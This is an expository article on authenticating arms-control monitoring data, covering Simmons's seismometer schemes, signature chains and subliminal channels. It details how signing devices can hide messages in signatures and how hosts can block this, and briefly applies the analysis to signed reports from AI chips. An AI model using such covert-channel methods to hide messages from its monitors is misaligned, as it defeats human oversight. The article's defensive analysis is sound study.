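# Monitoring data that the inspector can authenticate and the inspected state can read

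## Why the inspector wants signed data and the host wants readable data

Many arms control agreements rely on instruments placed on the territory of the state under inspection, the *host*. The *inspector*, which may be another state or an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), uses the data to judge whether the host is keeping the agreement. Some papers call the inspector the monitor or the verifier, and the host the prover. The host might alter the data before the inspector receives them, and the inspector might have built an instrument that collects more than the agreement allows. Since about 1970, engineers and cryptographers have worked on designs that let the host read everything an instrument sends but not change it without the inspector noticing. The work began with nuclear testing and now also applies to nuclear safeguards and to proposals to monitor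 the computer chips that run AI.

### A seismometer on the other side's soil

The standard example dates from the Cold War. A seismometer near an underground nuclear test can detect a much smaller explosion than a seismometer on another continent can. With seismometers on each other's territory, the United States and the Soviet Union could have lowered their limit on underground tests from 150 kilotons to perhaps ten, or even one. Suppose American engineers install a sealed seismometer at a Soviet site and leave it to run unattended. Its readings travel over a line that Soviet engineers control.

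The simplest arrangement is to send the readings as plain numbers. The Soviets can read them and check them against their own nearby seismometer. But the inspector cannot verify that the numbers came from the instrument. A Soviet engineer can cut the line and feed in invented readings, reduce a peak, or replay a recording of an earlier quiet period while a test is under way.

Encryption can authenticate messages, and armed forces have long used it for this purpose. *The Practice of Authentication* (Simmons, 1986) describes a common American military procedure. (Gustavus Simmons headed the mathematics department at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and developed much of the early theory.) Sender and receiver hold matching sealed packets, each containing the same short random sequence. The sender opens one, adds the sequence to the end of the message and encrypts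 both together. The receiver accepts the message only if the decrypted text ends with that sequence. If the sequence is r bits long, an opponent who cannot break the cipher has one chance in 2^r of guessing an acceptable message, which for 16 bits is one in 65,536.

Encrypting the readings would satisfy the Americans, but the Soviets would see a stream of apparently random digits leaving their territory from a sealed American box. The digits might encode only ground motion, or they might also include details of the weapon's design that the treaty gives the Americans no right to know, or information gathered by ordinary espionage. Soviet negotiators in the 1950s had already objected that inspections without a prior treaty commitment would help American spies. Giving the Soviets the key would not solve the problem. Conventional encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a host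 that can decrypt the readings can also encrypt false ones.

### What a workable design must do

These failures, together with two further ways for an agreement to break down, give five requirements:

1. The host cannot forge, alter or replay data without the inspector noticing.
2. The host can read everything the instrument sends, before it leaves or as it leaves.
3. Nothing travels hidden in what leaves, either in the readings or in the cryptographic material attached to them.
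4. The inspector notices when data are missing.
5. A third party can settle a dispute about whether a record is genuine.

The fourth is needed because a host that cannot fake an hour of quiet data can still disconnect the sensor for an hour. The fifth matters when the inspector makes an accusation. If the Americans announce that their seismometer recorded a forbidden test and the Soviets reply that the Americans made up the record, other governments need some way to decide whom to believe.

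The list stays close to the conditions in Simmons (1988), *How to Insure that Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy*. Simmons set a stricter condition on forgery, which was that no group of participants short of all of them together should be able to produce a fake that the rest cannot detect. He also simplified the problem considerably by assuming that the measuring system already exists and that cheating can happen only through the data. This leaves out tampering with the sensor's surroundings, such as packing a seismometer in foam so that its records are genuine but show very little ground motion.

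### Hashes, keys and signatures

A small example can illustrate the four cryptographic tools that matter here. In this example, the seismometer records four readings, 4, 7, 31 and 9, and the 31 is the explosion. The calculations below are much too small and regular to be secure, but they show what each party needs to know.

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. A toy version multiplies each reading by its position in the list, adds up the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 55. The readings 4, 7, 31 and 9 give 4 + 14 + 93 + 36 = 147, which leaves 37. If somebody lowers the 31 to a harmless 8, the total drops to 78 and the hash to 23, but also raising the first reading from 4 to 18 brings the hash back to 37. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two messages that share a hash. Even then, a hash alone does not protect the line, because computing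 it takes no secret. A host that changes the readings can send the new hash along with them.

*Encryption* makes data unreadable to anyone who lacks the key. Suppose the seismometer and Washington share the secret numbers 52, 18, 90 and 33. The instrument adds them to the readings, keeps the last two digits of each sum, and sends 56, 25, 21, 42. Washington subtracts the secret numbers to recover the readings. The host cannot read the transmission, but it can still alter it. A Soviet engineer who knows from his own seismometer that the third reading was 31 can subtract 23 from the third number sent, which turns 21 into 98 (again keeping two digits). Washington then subtracts 90 and gets 8, so the engineer has removed the explosion from the data without needing the key. Encryption protects against alteration only when its designers build in that protection, as in the military procedure, where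 the receiver expects a particular ending and a suitable cipher makes each part of the output depend on the whole message.

A *message authentication code* leaves the data readable and adds a tag that depends on a secret key. Suppose the instrument and Washington share the secret number 19. The instrument puts 19 in front of the readings and hashes all five numbers, which gives 217 and so a tag of 52. It sends the readable data followed by the tag, and Washington repeats the calculation and checks that the tag matches. This method was practical early on. *Data Transmission Authentication Techniques for Use in Unattended Surveillance Systems* (Johnson 1989) describes memory chips, filled with random authentication numbers, that Sandia developed for video and digital data. Authentication was chosen over encryption so that the data could travel "in the clear".

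The seismometer's problem is its shared key. Without the key, 19, the Soviets can read the data but cannot tell whether 52 is an honest tag or two digits of something else. Giving them the key would let them check the tag, but it would also let them make their own. An outside judge could not rely on the tag either, because Washington has the key and could have invented four readings and computed the matching tag.

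Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976, lets people check a signature without being able to make one. Each signer has a *key pair*, two mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. In practice, knowing the public key does not reveal the private one. A *digital signature* is a tag that the signer makes with the private key and anyone can check with the public key.

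In the RSA scheme, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, the public key in this example is 3 and 55, and the private key is 27. To sign the hash 37, the instrument raises 37 to the 27th power and divides by 55. The remainder, 38, is the signature. To check it, anyone can cube 38 to get 54,872, divide by 55 to find a remainder of 37, and compare that with their own hash of the readings. The doctored readings hash to 23, so the check fails. To pass the check, the host would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 55, and with only 55 candidates it would soon find one. Trying every candidate is impractical when the modulus (the number in the place of 55) is hundreds of digits long. The direct way to find the private key is to split the modulus into its prime factors, which is easy for 55 and extremely hard for a well-chosen large number.

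Older papers can confuse a newcomer because they use the language of encryption for signing. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (1990) describes signing as encrypting the hash with a secret key, and Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) has the host "decrypt" a message to inspect it. In both, the host holds the key that undoes the operation, so the operation keeps nothing secret from the host. Signing and encrypting are separate operations, and a designer can use one, both or neither. The seismometer should sign its readings and leave them unencrypted.

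In Omura's sketch, a tamper-proof module inside the seismometer signs each block of data, and the signed blocks go to both governments and perhaps to the United Nations. Each recipient can check the signatures, but the Soviets cannot forge them because they do not have the module's private key. In 1979, Sandia had announced a circuit board for the RSA calculations with this use in mind. The case for public-key signatures gets stronger as more states join, because any state that holds a shared key can use it to forge data. For this reason, the 1996 Sandia report *Authentication of Data for Monitoring a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* recommended public-key methods for multilateral agreements.

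A signature on plain data does well on the first two of the five requirements if the instrument includes the time or a running number in what it signs. This is needed because a replayed block still carries a valid signature. Running numbers also show when data is missing. If blocks 101, 102 and 104 arrive, the absence of 103 has to be explained. The inspector can't tell from the numbers why the block is missing, and an accidental power cut looks much like a deliberate one.

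Hidden content is harder for the host to rule out. The host can read the measurements but cannot predict the signature. Simmons showed that some signature schemes allow many valid signatures for the same message, so the choice of signature can carry a secret message. He called this a subliminal channel.

Disputes can be hard to settle even with a valid signature, which shows only that someone with the private key signed the data. If the Americans built the module and kept a copy of its key, they could have signed fake data showing an explosion that never happened, and the Soviets would certainly raise this objection. Simmons's later protocols answer it by chaining authentication channels from more than one party, so that each has to trust only the part it supplied. A judge must also know that the public key belongs to that seismometer. This is usually established with a certificate, a statement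 signed by a trusted body that links a key to its owner.

### Information barriers work the other way round

All of this assumes that the host can accept the inspector seeing the measurements. A host can probably share ground-motion data, but it cannot share detailed measurements of a nuclear warhead's radiation, because they could reveal the design. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) likewise distinguishes nuclear waste and spent fuel, for which the host and inspector can share all the relevant readings, from sensitive items, for which the output cannot go to the inspector even if the detectors are identical.

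The usual solution there is an *information barrier*, which consists of layers of hardware, software and procedure around the item and around any electronics that might hold sensitive data. The equipment inside compares a measurement with an agreed threshold and outputs only the result, for instance that the quantity of some material is above the threshold. MacArthur and colleagues point out that a barrier that protects the host's secrets this well is equally good at hiding from the inspector the evidence that would confirm the host's declaration.

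Both sides can read everything the seismometer records. The inspector can check the full record for oddities, compare it with records from other stations and re-examine it years later. With an information barrier, the inspector gets only a yes or a no and has to rely almost entirely on the equipment that produced it. A device can sign that answer as easily as it can sign a seismic record. The signature would show that the answer came from that device and that nobody changed it afterwards, but it would not be evidence that the answer was right.

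### Two meanings of authentication, and certification

The word "authentication" is confusing because people use it both for showing that an answer is genuine and for showing that it is right. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk 2015) distinguishes these two senses. The first, which can be called *equipment authentication*, means establishing that the hardware and software accurately report the state of whatever they monitor. The second, *data authentication*, means establishing that the data came from the specified equipment within the designated time window and have not been altered since. Cryptographers nearly always mean the second, while arms control specialists often mean the first. MacArthur and colleagues define authentication as confidence that the reported information reflects the true state of the monitored item, which requires much more than a signature can provide.

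Cryptography and physical protection depend on each other. A signature is useful only while the private key stays inside the right device, so physical protection is often discussed alongside cryptography. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*, for example, lists tamper-proof enclosures for sensors at inactive chemical weapon sites.

*Certification* is the host's counterpart to equipment authentication. Before the Soviets let the seismometer run, they would want to satisfy themselves that it is safe and that it contains no microphone, no radio transmitter and no other route by which sensitive information could get out. (The cryptographer's certificate for a public key is unrelated, despite the name.)

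MacArthur and colleagues concede that the two sides' positions seem unbalanced, because the host demands total confidence in its certification while the inspector must accept "appropriate" confidence in its authentication. They respond that most treaties are reciprocal, so a host that abuses its position will soon be the inspector at the other side's facility, and that either party can veto a design it does not trust. Reciprocity does little to correct the imbalance when only one side inspects, as when the IAEA inspects a state.

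The two sides also have a practical conflict that better cryptography does not remove. Each wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private before it goes into use. The inspector wants to be sure that the host has not tampered with it, and the host wants to be sure that the inspector has not added anything.

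## How a message can be authenticated without being secret

Simmons and his colleagues at Sandia encountered the seismometer problem in the early 1970s, several years before anyone published on public-key cryptography. Sandia had designed unattended seismic stations to check Soviet compliance with a proposed comprehensive test ban. Simmons used the term *authentication without secrecy* for a channel whose messages the host can read but not forge. The stations were apparently the first application to need such a channel, as Simmons recounts in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988).

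### Handing over the key afterwards

The only ciphers available in 1972 used a shared key. As a compromise, Simmons and two co-inventors, Stewart and Stokes, designed a device that sent the readings unencrypted and added a short *authenticator*, now called a message authentication code. To compute it, the device encrypted the data block by block and fed each result into the next step, so that the last result depended on every bit of the data.

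Simmons compares this with a tidier version that the US Federal Reserve used for electronic payments. The sender cuts the message into 64-bit blocks, combines the first block with a secret starting value and encrypts the result. The sender then combines that encrypted result with the second block, encrypts again, and repeats the process through the last block. The final 64-bit result is the authenticator, and somebody without the key has one chance in 2^64 of guessing it.

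Soviet engineers could follow the ground motion in real time, but they could not check the authenticator until the Americans handed over the key. They could then repeat the calculation and see whether they got the same digits. The Americans had to receive a block of data before releasing its key, because a host that had the key early could hold the block back, change the readings and compute a new authenticator. They also had to stop using the key as soon as they released it.

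Simmons argued that both sides had the same grounds to trust this arrangement, because either would have to solve the same hard problem to cheat. To forge a reading, the host would have to work out the key from the data and the authenticator. To smuggle out a message in place of the authenticator, the inspector would have to find a key that turned the real data into that message, because it would later have to produce a key that passed the host's check. The argument is convincing for a long hidden message but weaker for a short one. A device that could choose its key after seeing the data could try a few hundred keys and find one whose authenticator began with eight bits chosen by its builder.

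The host could check the data only after receiving the key, so if one key covered a month of data, the host would have to trust the inspector for a month. The designers therefore had the cipher generate a long series of session keys, one for each short block of data, and the host could receive each key after roughly the round-trip time of a satellite link. This could shorten the period of trust to almost nothing but could not eliminate it. In every round the host was more exposed than the inspector, because the data had already left by the time the host could check them.

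The authenticator's short length limited the damage, since 64 unexplained bits can hide at most 64 bits of espionage data. A longer authenticator would be harder to guess, which suited the inspector, but it could also hide more data, which worried the host. Cutting the data into shorter blocks increased the number of unexplained bits per day, because each block had its own authenticator.

### Reading first and forwarding afterwards

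Public-key cryptography made the compromise unnecessary. In the design that Simmons describes, the United States puts a two-key cryptographic unit down the borehole with the seismometer. The encryption key exists only inside the unit and in American hands, and the unit destroys its copy if anyone tampers with the package. The Soviets get the matching decryption key in advance, and other governments can have it too. (In today's language these are the private key and the public key.)

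The unit encrypts each batch of readings together with the station number, the date, the time and a message number. The Soviets decrypt the result as it comes up the borehole. They can hold it in a buffer until they have checked that it contains only seismic data and the agreed labels, and then send it on. The Americans decrypt it when it arrives and accept it only if the labels are what they expected.

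Simmons regarded the timing of the host's access as the vital difference between the two kinds of system. Under delayed release, a host that discovered a hidden message could only complain afterwards. If the host has the decryption key beforehand, it can refuse to forward the message. The inspector loses nothing by this, because the host still cannot forge messages.

### What sixteen zeros buy

The security of this scheme depends on something the inspector already knows about every genuine message. In Simmons's example, each reading is 48 bits long, and the device always adds sixteen zeros to the end before encrypting. Of the 2^64 possible 64-bit strings, the inspector will accept only the 2^48 that end in sixteen zeros.

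Encryption turns each 64-bit message into a different 64-bit string and scatters the acceptable ones among all the rest. A forger who does not have the encryption key cannot tell where they are. If he picks a string at random, the chance that it decrypts to something ending in sixteen zeros is

2^48 / 2^64 = 2^-16, or 1 in 65,536.

If a message contains m bits of data and r bits that the inspector expects in advance, 2^m of the 2^(m+r) possible strings are acceptable. A blind forgery therefore succeeds with probability 2^-r, whatever the size of the reading, which is the same probability as with the sealed military packets. These r bits are *redundant* in the sense that the inspector already knows them, and authentication depends on them. If r were zero, every string would decrypt to some possible reading, and the inspector would have no reason to reject any of them.

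The zeros, unlike the random sequences in those packets, do not have to be secret, because a forger who knows about them would still find it hard to produce a string that decrypts to them. A station number and a time stamp can replace the zeros if the inspector can predict them, and they also provide useful information.

The figure of 1 in 65,536 applies to a forger who guesses blindly, but a host with the decryption key can test its guesses in private. It can decrypt random 64-bit strings until one yields a message ending in sixteen zeros, which the inspector would accept. It will probably find one within about 65,000 attempts, which a computer can make quickly. The other 48 bits would be random, and random ground motion would look odd. To forge one particular quiet reading, the host would need something like 2^64 attempts. Still, sixteen bits are far too few when the host can test its own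 guesses. When the key is shared and secret, the host can test a guess only by sending it, and the inspector would notice thousands of rejected messages.

Modern digital signatures do the same job, but the readings are sent unencrypted and the expected information is their hash. The reader can compute this hash from the readings and so knows what the signature should yield, just as the inspector knows to expect the zeros. In the small RSA example, there were 55 possible remainders, so a blind guess would pass one time in 55. With a 256-bit hash, as used today, the chance is about one in 10^77, too small for a forger to succeed even by testing guesses in private. Signatures are also more convenient because one short signature can cover any amount of data and nobody has to decrypt the readings to see them.

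Redundancy makes it harder to forge a message by guessing, but it does not help if the forger can find the key. Simmons illustrates this with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's standard cipher at the time, which had a 56-bit key. Suppose a message, before encryption, consists of one bit of information followed by 63 ones. Only two of the 2^64 possible strings are acceptable, so a guess succeeds with probability 2^-63. But an opponent who sees one genuine encrypted message could in principle try all 2^56 keys, find the one that decrypts it to a string ending in 63 ones, and then use that key to forge messages. A theorem of Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane shows that if an opponent has unlimited computing power, no scheme with 2^56 keys can keep the chance of a successful forgery below 2^-28, or about four in a billion.

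Simmons pointed out that the DES scheme did hundreds of millions of times better than this limit only because nobody could carry out the search. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days. A treaty may run for decades, and the parties may dispute old records, so the keys have to resist future computers as well as current ones.

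### When the inspector is the forger

The two-key station does not protect the host from false accusations, because the Americans hold the encryption key and could authenticate invented data. For the same reason the Soviets can disown a genuine record of an explosion.

Whether it matters that the inspector could have forged the record depends on how it plans to use the evidence. Simmons recalls that the Soviet Union broke a joint moratorium on testing in 1961 and that the United States resumed atmospheric tests in 1962. A government that plans to respond by resuming its own tests only has to convince itself, and the two-key station is good enough for that. If it wants the United Nations or its NATO allies to act, it has to convince people who know that it could have made the record up.

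The 1972 system was even worse, because once the inspector released the key for a block, both sides could compute valid authenticators for it, and each could publicly present its own version of the same hour's data.

Armies tolerate this weakness in their own communications because a commander does not usually expect a subordinate to invent an order and attribute it to him. The sealed packets also give some protection, because a man who can produce his packet unopened evidently did not use its contents. But the problem is serious between adversaries. Simmons wrote in his 1987 paper *Authentication codes that permit arbitration* that a sender can disavow a message it sent, and a receiver can attribute to the sender a message it wrote itself. In both cases the victim knows what happened but cannot prove it to anyone else.

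One remedy is to add an arbiter and ensure that each potential cheat lacks some piece of information. In a small example from Simmons, the sender reports a coin toss by sending one of eight messages. The receiver secretly chooses four to accept, two meaning heads and two meaning tails, and tells only the arbiter which four. The arbiter gives the sender one message from each pair. An outsider who sends a message at random has a one-half chance that the receiver will accept it. A receiver who wants to invent a message has to guess which of two the arbiter would vouch for. A sender who wants to deny a message later has to find one that the receiver will accept but the arbiter never issued, which also has a one-half chance of success.

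In this example, the sender transmits three bits to communicate one, and the other two protect against outsiders and against the parties themselves. With longer messages, the designers could make the chance of successful cheating as small as they liked, and the guarantee would hold even against a cheater with unlimited computing power. But the arbiter chose the sender's messages and could send them itself, so two superpowers would have had trouble agreeing on an arbiter.

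### Three channels in series

Sandia looked for a design in which nobody had to trust the arbiter either. Its engineers considered combining secret numbers from the host, the inspector and the arbiter into one key, so that even two of them together could not predict it. The logic was sound, but according to Simmons the problem was trusting the equipment. The combined key has to exist inside some machine, and whoever builds that machine could copy it.

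Simmons (1983), in *Verification of Treaty Compliance*, presented the alternative as the "fourth, and hopefully final, iteration" of Sandia's treaty systems, and he described it again in a 1988 paper. Each party builds an authentication unit with its own private key, and the units go down the borehole together. The data pass through each unit in turn, and each adds a layer of encryption. The parties share all the decryption keys, so any of them can decrypt and read the data.

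Small RSA keys can show how this works. Let the number 8 stand for a reading together with its labels. The three units have these keys:

| Unit | Private step | Public check |
|---|---|---|
| Host's | Raise to the 7th power, divide by 33, keep the remainder | Cube, divide by 33, keep the remainder |
| Inspector's | Raise to the 27th power, divide by 55, keep the remainder | Cube, divide by 55, keep the remainder |
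| Arbiter's | Raise to the 43rd power, divide by 85, keep the remainder | Cube, divide by 85, keep the remainder |

The host's unit turns 8 into 2, the inspector's unit turns 2 into 18, and the arbiter's unit turns 18 into 52, which is sent out of the borehole. Any reader can work backwards with the public checks. Dividing the cube of 52 by 85 gives a remainder of 18, dividing the cube of 18 by 55 gives a remainder of 2, and the cube of 2 is 8, the original number.

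Suppose the host wants the record to show 4. It can do the first step with its own private key, which gives 16. It then needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 55, and only the inspector's private key gives that directly. After that, it would need the arbiter's private key. With numbers this small, it could find the answers by trial, as in the earlier example. The inspector would face the same problem if it wanted to change the record of a quiet hour to show an explosion, because it lacks the host's and the arbiter's private keys.

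Collusion changes less than one might expect:

| Who pools private keys | Can they forge a record that passes every check? | What they gain by publishing their keys |
|---|---|---|
| Any one party | No, two keys are missing | Very little, since each of the others is still one key short |
| Host and arbiter | No, the inspector's key is missing | Outsiders can no longer rule out a forgery by the inspector |
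| Inspector and arbiter | No, the host's key is missing | Outsiders can no longer rule out a forgery by the host |
| Host and inspector | No, the arbiter's key is missing | Outsiders can no longer rule out a forgery by the arbiter |
| All three | Yes | Nothing more, since they can already deceive any outsider |

The last column addresses a trick that could be used against any signature scheme. A host caught by its own data could publish its private key and claim that the evidence is worthless because anyone might have used the key. This fails with three units in series, because the inspector would then hold only two of the three keys and still could not forge the data, so the evidence would remain valid.

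If the arbiter also publishes its key, the inspector holds all three. The inspector still knows that the record is genuine, because nobody else has the inspector's key, but it can no longer prove this to other governments. Simmons observed that this unlikely worst case leaves the inspector in the same position as the simpler two-key station would have.

By the same reasoning, two units are not enough to settle disputes, although Simmons's abstracts mention joining "two or more" channels. If only the host and the inspector contribute keys, the host can publish its own, which gives the inspector the complete set, and then dismiss any incriminating record as a forgery. Someone whom the judges do not suspect of helping the accuser must therefore hold a third key. A government that suspects everyone can ask to add its own unit. The units can use different algorithms and key lengths, so no state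 has to rely on another's mathematics. Parties can also replace a leaked key. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, a 1999 Sandia paper, reports equipment for the test-ban network that changed its key pair on command.

The design depends on every unit in the chain working. If each one runs 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, all three run together only 97 percent of the time, and each gap is a possible source of suspicion. A designer today could have the three units sign the same readings in parallel, so that if one failed, there would still be two signatures to check. The order of the units in the chain also matters. If the host's unit came first and were the only one connected to the seismometer, it could alter the readings before the others added their layers. The later units need to receive the sensor's output directly and compare it with what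 the earlier units pass on. In Simmons's description, the units exchange data as well as ciphers, which would make this comparison possible.

Simmons wrote in 1983 that "a complete technical solution is in hand", and he repeated the claim in 1988. It holds for the problem as he defined it, which assumed a trustworthy sensor. All the units depend on one seismometer. If someone interferes with what it can detect, the host, the inspector and the arbiter will each authenticate the same misleading record. The claim also depends on every layer being free of subliminal channels.

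## Hidden messages inside signatures and how the host can block them

Even a host that reads every measurement may miss a message hidden in the signatures. If a reading has two valid signatures, the builder of the device can let one mean yes and the other no, and both will pass the host's check. The builder cannot do this if each reading has only one valid signature, because the signature then adds no information to the reading.

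### The thousand silos

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of these channels to a scheme for counting missiles that the United States was considering in 1978. The Soviet Union would verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The United States was the host, and the Soviets needed signatures that they could check and the Americans could not forge.

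Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the plan. Giant trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, and observers could not tell whether a truck was loaded. An attacker would have had to destroy all 1,000 silos to be sure of destroying the missiles. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign that single bit and send it to Moscow through an American facility. But ten more bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand, and the signature had room for hidden bits. The earliest hidden channels that Simmons found carried only a couple of bits, but at two bits per signature, five reports would have been enough to identify a silo.

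Some readers have reasonably doubted the treaty history in this story and suggested that Simmons confused two missiles. Blair (2004) writes in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that the Minuteman force had grown to 1,000 missiles in the 1960s, which fits badly with 100 missiles hidden among 1,000 silos. The best-known "shell game" of the period involved the MX, a newer missile. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* describes a plan to shuttle MX missiles along tracks between many protected shelters. The flaw in the signatures is the same for either missile. The shell game never went ahead, and Anderson's chapter reports that a later treaty used a simpler method, in which the Soviets could name twenty silos and have them uncapped for their satellites to see.

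### One hidden bit and its cost

Simmons explained the idea with the two-key station, where the host holds a decryption key and reads each message before forwarding it. The inspector says the device contains one encryption key, but it contains two, and the host's decryption key undoes either. The device encrypts a reading with one key to send a hidden 0 and with the other to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the result and finds the reading it expected. The inspector decrypts it too, then encrypts the reading with each key to see which one produces the string that arrived.

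Hiding a message this way weakens the inspector's protection against forgery. In the example with sixteen zeros, a second valid encryption for each reading doubles the number of acceptable strings, so a blind forger's chance of success rises from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 32,768. In general, hiding l bits leaves r − l of the r authentication bits. Hiding ten bits, enough to identify a silo, would leave six of the sixteen, and a blind forgery would succeed one time in 64.

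Simmons showed that detecting the second key could be as hard for the host as breaking the cipher. However, his first working version relied on products of three prime numbers, and he could not extend it to carry much data.

### The ElGamal version

Two new signature schemes removed that limit in 1984. John Pollard broke one within a week of Simmons's talk on the subject. The other, by Taher ElGamal, survived and is related to several schemes in use today.

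An ElGamal signer publishes a prime p and a generator g, a number whose powers leave every remainder from 1 to p − 1 on division by p. The signer keeps a secret number u and publishes k, the remainder of g^u. To sign a message m, the signer does the following:

1. Pick a fresh one-time number h that shares no factor with p − 1.
2. Compute x, the remainder of g^h on division by p.
3. Find y such that ux + hy and m leave the same remainder on division by p − 1.

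The signature is the pair (x, y). Anyone can check it by testing whether k^x · x^y and g^m leave the same remainder on division by p. They do, because k^x · x^y equals g^(ux + hy) modulo p.

An honest signer picks h at random. In Simmons's scheme, the signer uses the hidden message as h instead. Take p = 23, g = 5 and u = 6, so that k = 8, and suppose the device must sign the message 9 and hide the number 7 in the signature. Since 5^7 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23, x is 17. The device then needs a y for which 6 × 17 + 7y leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 22. It can use y = 15, because 102 + 105 = 207 = 9 × 22 + 9. The signature is (17, 15).

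The host's check succeeds. On division by 23, 8^17 leaves a remainder of 13 and 17^15 leaves 15. The product of these remainders, 195, leaves 11, and so does 5^9. The inspector makes the same check and then uses u, which is 6, to calculate 9 − 6 × 17 = −93, which leaves 17 on division by 22. The inspector then finds that 7 is the number that, when multiplied by 15, also leaves 17 on division by 22.

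If the device had hidden a 3, the signature would have been (10, 5), which also passes. To tell the two cases apart without u, the host would have to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23 and which leaves 10. This is quick with a modulus as small as 23 but impractical with one several hundred digits long.

In this version, the hidden message takes no authentication bits from the inspector. The open message, x and y are each about as long as p, so the signed message has three roughly equal parts. One part's worth of bits carries the open message, another protects against forgery, and the hidden message uses the third, which is spare. A signed message can therefore carry about as much hidden data as open data.

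In exchange, the hidden reader must know u, and anyone who knows u can forge the signer's signature. A spy might hesitate to give an accomplice that power, but an inspector that supplied the seismometer may already know u, because it could have generated u in its own laboratory and kept a copy. Anderson's chapter describes the usual remedy, which is to generate the keys inside the package after both sides have sealed it. That helps only if the host also trusts the key generator, since a rigged one could produce keys that its builder can predict.

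ElGamal's scheme has some smaller defects as a way to hide messages. The toy signature can hide only one of ten values, because only ten numbers below 22 share no factor with 22. With some signatures, even a reader who knows u cannot feasibly recover the hidden number. Simmons's *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993) found that the DSA, a US government standard, can avoid each of these difficulties, including the need to share the key, but not all of them at once.

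A device can also hide a few bits for a reader who does not know the private key. Its builder and the reader agree, for example, that bits 72 to 81 of the signature will carry the message, and the device tries one-time numbers until those bits match it. Ten bits take about a thousand tries and twenty take about a million, so the capacity grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries. Simmons (1998), in *Results concerning the bandwidth of subliminal channels*, discusses his conjecture that a limit of this kind holds whenever the sender does not fully trust the hidden reader. The limit offers little protection in a treaty instrument, because the device can use the hidden bits to send its private key. At ten bits per signature, 26 signatures would deliver a 252-bit key, and the inspector could then use the full capacity.

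*Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) proves that an attacker can subvert every randomised algorithm in this way. The altered device keeps generating ordinary outputs until it finds one that gives the next hidden bits when scrambled with a secret key. If the outputs are varied enough, an observer without the key cannot tell the altered device's outputs from those of an honest one. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) shows that for a broad class of signature schemes, a single random bit per signature is enough to leak the whole signing key over time.

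### Allowing only one valid signature

The most direct defence is to use a *unique* signature scheme, in which each message has exactly one valid signature, so the device has no choice of signature. The cubing version of RSA is an example.

Ateniese and colleagues proved that unique signatures resist a subverted signing device as long as everything the device outputs passes verification. The host can enforce this condition by verifying each signature before forwarding it. This also stops a device that behaves well until it receives a particular reading and then outputs its private key in place of the signature. The host should write its own checking software, because an opponent can subvert checking software too. Bellare, Riepel and Shea (2025) showed this for hash functions and signature verification in *Public-Algorithm Substitution Attacks*.

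If a data sheet lists only "RSA", the host should ask which version, because one common version, RSA-PSS, mixes a random value into each signature, which reopens the channel. The inspector's engineers could also reopen it by choosing a public key that allows several valid signatures for the same message. If they choose 91 as the modulus instead of 55, for example, nine different numbers, including 1, 9 and 16, have cubes that leave a remainder of 1. The definition of a unique signature assumes an honestly generated key, so the host should ask for proof that the modulus has the right form, which can be given without revealing the prime factors. The public key can itself contain a hidden message, but it can hide very little because it stays the same for years.

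Unique signatures also have engineering drawbacks. *Deterministic ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures with Additional Randomness* (Preuß Mattsson, 2022) reports that determinism can make elliptic-curve signatures vulnerable to attackers who measure the device's physical emissions or induce faults in it, and recommends putting some randomness back. An engineer who wants to protect the key from these attacks therefore has a reason to add the randomness that the host wants to remove. A large quantum computer could also break RSA.

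### Why a promise of determinism is not enough

Many newer devices sign with EdDSA, a fast scheme in which the signer derives the one-time number by hashing the private key together with the message. An honest device therefore always gives the same signature for the same message, which seems to be what the host wants.

The host cannot check that the device follows this rule, because the verification equation accepts any one-time number and only someone with the private key can repeat the hash. Hartl (2018) calculates in *Subliminal Channels in High-Speed Signatures* that a device that ignores the rule can hide about 252 bits in each 512-bit signature of the common Ed25519 version. A hidden reader recovers them with the private key, much as in the toy example. Having the device sign the same message twice would prove little, because a dishonest device could also produce the same signature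 both times.

As a counterpart to the 2017 proof about randomised algorithms, any substitute for a deterministic algorithm can be detected by comparing the device's output with the correct output. For EdDSA, computing the correct output requires the private key. The device could publish each private key after its last use, which would let the host recompute all the old signatures. But by then any hidden data would have left the country, and anyone could forge records under the old key.

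The host can at least shrink the channel by limiting how often the device signs. Hartl considers sensors in electricity grids that send between 10 and 60 measurements a second. At 50 signatures a second, the signatures can carry 12,600 hidden bits a second, or about 136 megabytes a day. If the device instead signed one hash an hour covering all the readings since the last one, the capacity would fall to 6,048 bits a day, less than a kilobyte. The inspector would then wait up to an hour for data that it can authenticate. The same calculation applies to an AI chip that signs reports about itself. Hartl also examines several ways to close the channel in EdDSA completely and concludes that none is viable in practice.

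### Choosing the random number together

If a scheme needs a random number, the host can help choose it. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) gives such a protocol for another signature scheme, and the ElGamal numbers can illustrate it.

The device again tries to hide a 7. It computes 17, the remainder when 5^7 is divided by 23, and sends the host a *commitment* to it. The host cannot yet read the 17, and the device can no longer change it. The host then picks a random number, here 2, and the device must add it to its 7, so the one-time number becomes 9. The new x is the remainder of 17 × 5^2, which is 11, and the matching y is 1. The device opens the commitment to reveal the 17, and the host confirms that 17 × 25 leaves 11 on division by 23.

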